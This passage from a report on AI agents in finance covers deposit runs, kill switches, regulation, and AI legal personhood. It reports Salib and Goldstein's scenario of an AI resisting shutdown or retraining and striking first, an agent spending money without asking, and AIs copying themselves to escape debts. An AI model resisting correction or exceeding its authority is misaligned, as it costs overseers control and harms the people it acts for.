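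A customer who uses a general-purpose assistant for financial advice may have no regulated firm behind that advice. The existing duties do not reach far enough in such cases, because there is no senior manager to hold to them. In the research for the Mills Review, about 26% of people trusted tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and few realised that the formal routes to compensation would not apply. Rathi told MPs that the boundary of regulation may eventually have to move, but regarded this as a decision for society and Parliament.

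### When every agent does its job

Barr warned that even legitimate agents could speed up a bank run. Customers can already withdraw money quickly by phone. Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and the bank failed the next day.

AI agents could move deposits out of a bank without any panic. Suppose a bank holds £10 billion of insured savings. International liquidity rules typically let it assume that about 5% of the most stable deposits, or £500 million, would leave during a month of stress. If customers with a tenth of the savings used agents that moved everything to the best rate, a rival's better offer could take £1 billion in a morning. Deposit insurance would not help much, because these customers would not be leaving out of fear of losing money. The bank would probably have other cash and could borrow from the Bank of England, but the 5% assumption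 is based on people who rarely bother to switch.

Mills mentions the same possibility of constantly moving money, and Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee thinks such movements could leave firms and regulators less time to react, even if every agent does what its owner intended. Requiring each firm to control its own agents would not prevent this. Requirements to hold more cash against accounts that agents can empty, or accounts that need notice before a withdrawal, would address it more directly, but either would leave savers with less interest or convenience.

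In trading, the proposed remedy is a market-wide kill switch. American markets already have a market-wide halt tied to the S&P 500. British and EU trading venues must be able to stop trading in a security when its price moves sharply, but they have no similar halt for the whole market. Breeden's version would differ from both if it depended on whether AI models were to blame. Someone would then have to identify the cause within minutes, whereas regulators took months to explain the 2010 flash crash. A trigger based on prices would be much easier to use because nobody would have to identify the cause first.

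Halting only AI agents would let everyone else keep trading, but it would require labels on the agents' orders. The labels that European firms already supply identify the algorithm but not the model behind it. A selective halt could also make a fall in prices worse. If agents placed most of the buy orders, removing them would leave sellers with few buyers, much as the automatic pauses at trading firms did in 2010. Halting all trading avoids this problem but prevents investors from protecting themselves.

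Breeden did not choose between these designs. The Bank hopes to learn from the simulated market in Project Logos which features of agents cause herding and which guardrails would help. She also asked whether an agent's objectives could take account of public policy goals. A firm that designed its agents this way would give up some profit unless its rivals did the same, so regulators would probably have to require it.

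### What supervisors have adopted so far

The British measures up to November 2026 mostly interpret or extend existing rules. In October the FCA published its first observations of good and poor practice from that year's tests of AI at firms. According to Legal 500, it also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will cover significant AI failures and near misses. Near misses matter because an agent that almost sends money to a thief causes no loss that would alert anyone. The rule depends on firms recognising near misses, and the weak monitoring that many reported in the October survey gives reason to doubt that they will.

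Mills made seven recommendations, and the FCA's board and executives decide what to do with them. Besides the foundations for agentic finance, the recommendations include monitoring the shift to autonomous models and adapting the rules, securing the boundary of regulation, and giving the FCA its own AI tools to detect patterns that no single firm can see. These tools would address a weakness in supervision, since a supervisor that looks at one firm at a time cannot detect herding.

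The Bank of England published its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) on 26 November. According to Business Quarter's summary of the Bank's November assessment, the Financial Policy Committee thinks the use of agents in systemically important functions is still limited, and wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, consulted on sound practices for adopting AI. CNA reported at the time that the FSB wanted tighter safeguards because agents posed a distinct challenge to human oversight. Its 12 practices cover areas including management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. The FSB cannot impose them, so they take effect only where national authorities or firms adopt them. Banks that already have to control their algorithms would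 recognize most of these areas, which suggests that international regulators, too, expect to build on what exists.

American regulators have mostly told firms that existing duties apply to their use of AI, as CFTC staff did in a December 2024 advisory. In 2023 the SEC proposed requiring brokers and advisers to remove conflicts of interest from technology that steers investors, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Earlier, in 2015, the CFTC proposed that firms trading their own money by algorithm through a direct connection to an exchange should register and keep their source code available for inspection. Firms objected strongly to the source code requirement. The agency abandoned the plan in 2020 and adopted general principles that leave the detailed controls to the exchanges.

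That history bears on Selig's plans, which the trade publication Risk.net reported under the headline *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. Rules for exchanges would extend the 2020 approach, while a register of trading agents would revive the one that failed. An inspector would also learn less from an agent's source code than from an ordinary algorithm's, because much of the agent's behaviour comes from a model that the firm may not own. Records of the agent's instructions, the tools it could use and the steps it took would be more useful.

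The EU's position is closest to the argument for relying on existing duties, but it has put more detail in writing. In May 2024 ESMA told investment firms that management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, or set the price of their life and health insurance, as high-risk, but does not list algorithmic trading there. Since January 2025 the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to manage the risks of their technology suppliers and report major incidents. It also lets European authorities directly oversee the most critical suppliers, including some of the companies behind the agents. But the law concerns the reliability of the service, so it does not address bad trades made by a model that is running without interruption.

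## Whether an AI system could own money and trade in its own name

In almost every case so far, the money that a program moved belonged to people or to a company. Supervisors trying to determine who is responsible for an AI agent usually assume that it has an owner, even if the owner is hard to find. But an agent could have no owner, keep what it earns and spend it on its own behalf. American law has no category for such an agent, though some scholars have argued that it should create one or has already done so by accident.

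### Five things a trader needs

A program can control money without owning any of it. A fund manager can sell a client's shares, but the client still owns them and takes the profit or loss. An AI agent with a card or a brokerage login is in a similar position, except that the manager has legal duties and the agent has none. To trade in its own name, it would need five things that a company already has:

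| What a market participant needs | A company | An AI system in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| To hold property | Yes | No |
| To make contracts | Yes | Only on behalf of a person or company |
| To open an account | Yes, once the bank has identified it | No bank account, though it can hold the key to a crypto wallet |
| To be sued | Yes | No, so the claimant has to sue a user, developer or operator |
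| To be made to pay | Yes, up to the value of its assets | No |

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) relays an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law. According to the firm, agents can now do work similar to a financial manager's, but a court cannot order software to pay damages.

A person may be able to own assets, control them or make binding contracts without being able to do all three. A child can own shares but can back out of most contracts. A thief who copies the key to a crypto wallet controls the coins without owning them. An AI system that holds a key also has control without ownership.

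A bank account is much harder for an AI system to get. American banks must verify their customers' identities and, for most companies, record at least one human who controls the business.

### Whose contract is it?

Software has been making contracts for decades, and American lawyers decided early whose contracts they are. The main text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without a person reviewing it.

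Suppose the woman who told her AI agent to refill the fridge is at work when the agent and the grocer's software agree on a $74.60 basket. Under section 14 of the Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. She cannot get out of the contract by pointing out that she never considered a particular item. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* shows that the state enacted the provision in almost identical words.

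Under Section 9 of the Act, an electronic record or signature is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, which, according to the comment, includes the acts of the person's electronic agent. The comment says this rule is meant to avoid attributing a record to a machine. The Act's definition of a person includes individuals, companies, trusts, governments and "any other legal or commercial entity", so an AI system would have to become one of these before it could be a party.

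The Act gives the woman less help if something goes wrong. Someone who types 10 instead of 1 while ordering from a shop's software can cancel if the software gave no chance to correct the mistake, provided they report it promptly, return or destroy the goods as instructed, and have not used them. This protection covers only an individual's own error when using somebody else's program. If the woman's agent orders ten chickens by mistake, she has to rely on the general law of mistake, which is usually less generous.

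The Act also leaves out most of the Uniform Commercial Code, including the articles on bank transfers and securities, so it covers her contract with the grocer but not the payment. The drafters explained that payment systems involve many parties besides the buyer and seller. Article 4A and the securities rules reach a similar result by tying each order to a customer or a firm.

All this rests on the idea that the program is a tool. The drafters expected programs to act within preset instructions, but they saw that this might change within the useful life of the Act. They wrote that if programs learned to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly, but the drafters did not say how.

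Treating an agent as a tool still works reasonably well when it shops for somebody, because the contract can bind the user, but it fails when nobody is using the agent. The federal law on electronic signatures, passed in 2000, accepts contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person being bound. A seller who delivered goods to an agent without an owner might have no one to sue for the price.

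### Truth Terminal and its millions

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that appeared in 2024, is the best-known example of an AI system said to have its own fortune. Andy Ayrey, a researcher and artist from New Zealand, built it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama model on his conversations with a version of Anthropic's Claude. He let it post on X, where it told obscene jokes and preached an invented religion based on an old internet shock image. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin.

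MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* recounts that when Andreessen asked where to send the money, the chatbot made up an address. Anything sent there would have been lost. Ayrey noticed, created a real wallet and corrected the post.

In October an unknown person created a token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, inspired by the chatbot's religion. Another user invited the chatbot to give an address so that people could send it GOAT. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) puts the chatbot's holding at about 1.93 million GOAT, which passed $1 million when the price reached $0.52.

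The price then fell by nearly 60% after someone took a spelling mistake in one of the posts as proof that a human was writing them, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. Buyers evidently cared whether a machine was in charge.

The chatbot was in charge of less than they may have thought. It wrote its own posts, but Ayrey chose among alternative versions of its output, decided which messages it answered and filtered out racism. He also held the keys, and MDZ reports that the chatbot never had access to the wallet that received the GOAT. MDZ describes it as having access to the bitcoin wallet and using $1,000 to pay Ayrey for an image-making service. But Lazar, writing at the time, says that it could act only through Ayrey, so he probably made that payment at its request. For the same reason, the chatbot could not itself have sent money to the many people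 who tried to trick it into doing so.

Ayrey controlled the chatbot's wallet, influenced the posts that moved the price and, with 1.25 million GOAT of his own, stood to gain from a rise. In a statement relayed in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, he said he had not traded since the excitement began because he knew too much about how the chatbot worked. He promised to move its wallet to a trust or something similar, and to leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent way to govern them.

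A trust would have made a trustee the legal owner. By early 2025 Ayrey had instead decided on a non-profit foundation, Truth Collective, with a council of people to guide the project. The foundation manages the wallet and the intellectual property. CryptoRank reports that lawyers also looked for a way to assign the tokens to the chatbot without leaving Ayrey with a large tax bill on paper gains. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* describes the foundation as a short-term arrangement, with the aim of eventually making the chatbot an autonomous entity. It also reports that some of another joke token, Fartcoin, had been sold or exchanged privately after a discussion about how to avoid disturbing the market price.

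MDZ says the chatbot's tokens were worth $66 million at their peak. The 1.93 million GOAT that Lazar counted would have been worth only about $2 million even when all GOAT were valued at $1 billion. The rest would have to come from later gifts, such as the tokens that people still send in the hope of a mention. Many joke tokens trade so thinly that a large sale would make the price collapse, so $66 million is a poor guide to what the foundation could have spent. GOAT had lost most of its value by the end of 2025.

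Unlike the chatbot, the foundation can own property, sign contracts, hold accounts, be sued and pay a judgment, so the chatbot has never legally been a millionaire. Ayrey's account shows that an AI system can still influence money it doesn't own. In Agnew's interview, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he says that the chatbot's humour persuaded him to act on its behalf.

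### A company with nobody in it

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in articles from 2014 and 2015 that a program could gain something close to legal standing without any new law. His method uses the limited liability company, or LLC, an American form of business whose owners, called members, can write nearly all of its internal rules.

A program may not need to be a legal person to control property in practice. Someone could set up an LLC as its only member, with an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever the program decides. They could then transfer money to the company and resign. If the company survives without members, the program controls a legal person that can own property, make contracts and be sued.

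The arrangement is weakest after the founder resigns, because under the uniform LLC law a company normally dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern reads the law as letting the operating agreement override this rule, and he suggests as an alternative that two such companies could own each other. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on AI regulation, replied in 2018 that courts would not read the statutes that way, since legislators plainly assumed that people would run these companies. Scherer is probably right about how most judges would react, but someone would first have to bring a case, and nobody inside the company would have a reason to do so.

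A company that no human controls would struggle to open a bank account, because the bank has to name a person who controls it. The company could hold crypto instead, or its founder could open the account before resigning and not tell the bank. The second option deceives the bank, which makes the founder an obvious person to prosecute.

### Rights as a reason to cooperate

Bayern asked what the law already permits. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, recommends that the law give capable AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue, mainly for the sake of human safety.

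They imagine an AI system with goals that conflict with those of humans. Humans might want to switch it off or retrain it, and it might want to prevent that. Each side has a reason to strike first. Suppose the outcomes are worth these amounts to each side (the numbers are only for illustration):

| What the two sides do | Without trade | With trade worth 4 to each |
|---|---|---|
| Both leave the other alone | 5 each | 9 each |
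| One attacks and the other does not | 8 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 8 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Both attack | 2 each | 2 each |

Without trade, attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does. It is worth 8 rather than 5 if the other side is peaceful, and 2 rather than 0 if the other side attacks. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and both sides end up with 2. If peace also brings years of profitable trade, leaving a peaceful partner alone is worth 9 and attacking it is worth only 8.

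Trade depends on legal rights because a promise is worth little to a party that cannot enforce it. If an AI system designs a drug in return for computing time, its developer could take the design and withhold the computing time. An AI system that expected this would have no reason to bargain unless it could own the payment and go to court to enforce the deal.

The table also shows a limit of the argument. Even with trade, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, since 2 is more than 0. Rights make peace possible, but each side still has to believe that the other prefers it. The gains from trade could also shrink. Salib and Goldstein rely partly on comparative advantage, the principle that even a party that is better at everything gains by leaving some work to others. This holds while the stronger party's time is scarce, but an AI system that could easily copy itself might prefer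 the other side's land and electricity to its labour.

Lazar gives a different reason for legal standing. If an agent supports itself for years from its own resources, and can gain and lose, treating it as software somebody operates starts to look like a fiction. He leaves open whether the law should then treat it as a separate entity, and whether someone it defames should be able to sue it.

### Nobody to deter, and somebody hiding

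Critics object that legal standing would give an AI system the benefits of being a person without the fear of losing a job or liberty, which deters people from misconduct. Salib and Goldstein's proposal partly addresses this, because an AI system with property has something to lose. But a fine deters a system only if the prospect of losing money changes what it does. Agents trading mostly simulated money took no more care when they had to state their liquidation risk, which is weak evidence that it does not. An AI system could also move its work to a fresh copy and leave its debts with the old one, which no human debtor can do.

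The other danger is that people could use legal personality for machines to shift liability onto an entity that has nothing, as the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017. Suppose a company run by a program has $50,000 and sends faulty orders that cost other traders $2 million. The traders can recover at most 2.5 cents for each dollar they lost. If the founder has been collecting the company's profits as consulting fees, the founder has made money while the other traders bear the losses. Courts can sometimes reach the person behind a sham company, but claimants would have to find that person first. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor who took Bayern's argument seriously, concluded in 2018 that such companies would be especially useful to criminals.

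Cryptoast's *ElizaOS : Le fondateur déclare le token « mort » après un procès* (2026) describes a crypto project, first called ai16z, whose token reached a total value of over $2.6 billion in January 2025 before collapsing. A class action filed in New York in April 2026 alleged that the project had passed itself off as an investment fund run by an independent AI, while its founder, Shaw Walters, and other insiders controlled it. In August, Walters said that the project had spent all its remaining money on a settlement and that its foundation was dissolving. He called the demand ridiculous, and no court ruled on the allegations. If an independent AI had run the fund as advertised, the investors would have had no person or company to sue.

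Requiring minimum capital, as for banks, or insurance, as for drivers, would address much of the problem of companies that lack the assets to pay for harm they cause. Insurers would have to price the risk of an AI system's mistakes, which is difficult because the systems have such a short record.

### Legislatures that have said no

Several American states have already passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. Idaho's 2022 law denies legal personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. In 2024, Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, but by 2020 it was arguing that AI systems should have no legal personality.

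A law like Idaho's would not clearly prevent what Bayern describes, because the legal person in his plan is an ordinary company. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would go further by barring AI systems from owning property, including financial accounts and digital assets, and from serving as a company's manager, director or officer. The owners or users of an AI system would generally be responsible for the harm it caused. The bill would therefore close the gap that Bayern found, but it would also rule out the experiment that Salib and Goldstein want to try.

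Courts can use these laws to decide who owns the money, but the laws don't stop a program from holding a crypto key. Anyone trying to recover the money still has to obtain that key or find an exchange that will freeze the coins.

### Registered wallets

In September 2025, Peter Denton, who works in the Bank of England's payments operations, proposed limiting AI agents without first deciding what they are. Writing on Bank Underground, the staff blog cited earlier, he compares the idea with controls on the advanced chips used to train AI models. Those controls are possible because chips are easy to count and come from few suppliers. Denton argues that payments share these features, since most money passes through a few banks, card networks and messaging systems that can see and block transfers. Governments already use these firms to enforce sanctions.

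Denton stresses that caps and the kill switch, which cuts an agent off from payment networks, are reversible, so regulators could relax them if fears about AI agents turned out to be exaggerated. He also wants regulators to prepare, before any emergency, the powers to cut off agents in high-risk situations. He leaves open who would hold those powers. The central bank could handle cases that threaten financial stability while consumer regulators keep the register, or a new authority could do both.

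In one of Denton's examples, a Washington Post journalist asked an OpenAI agent about cheap eggs, and it spent $31 on a dozen without asking first, including a $3 tip and a $3 priority fee. A $20 cap would have blocked the purchase, but a more typical weekly grocery limit would have allowed it. Caps are better at containing large losses than at preventing bad decisions, and containing losses is their main purpose in Denton's proposal.

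Registration would also create a record for "know your agent" checks, and a regulator could require each wallet's registration to list a responsible person or company. That would preserve the principle behind the 1999 Act for agents whose owners would otherwise be hard to find.

Denton acknowledges that crypto is the obvious gap, but replies that an agent would still have to convert it to ordinary money to buy most things, and that the exchanges handling the conversion can check who is selling. He also expects even decentralised networks to come to depend on a few large exchanges and token issuers, which regulators could supervise. Researchers at IC3, an academic initiative that studies blockchains, warned in 2026 that AI agents holding crypto could become hard to stop.

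Denton's reply is convincing for an agent that needs to pay wages or rent. It is weaker for an agent that needs only computing power and data, because the x402 sellers described earlier already accept stablecoins for both. Such an agent might never need to convert its money, which would leave the stablecoin issuer's power to freeze tokens as the main check on it.
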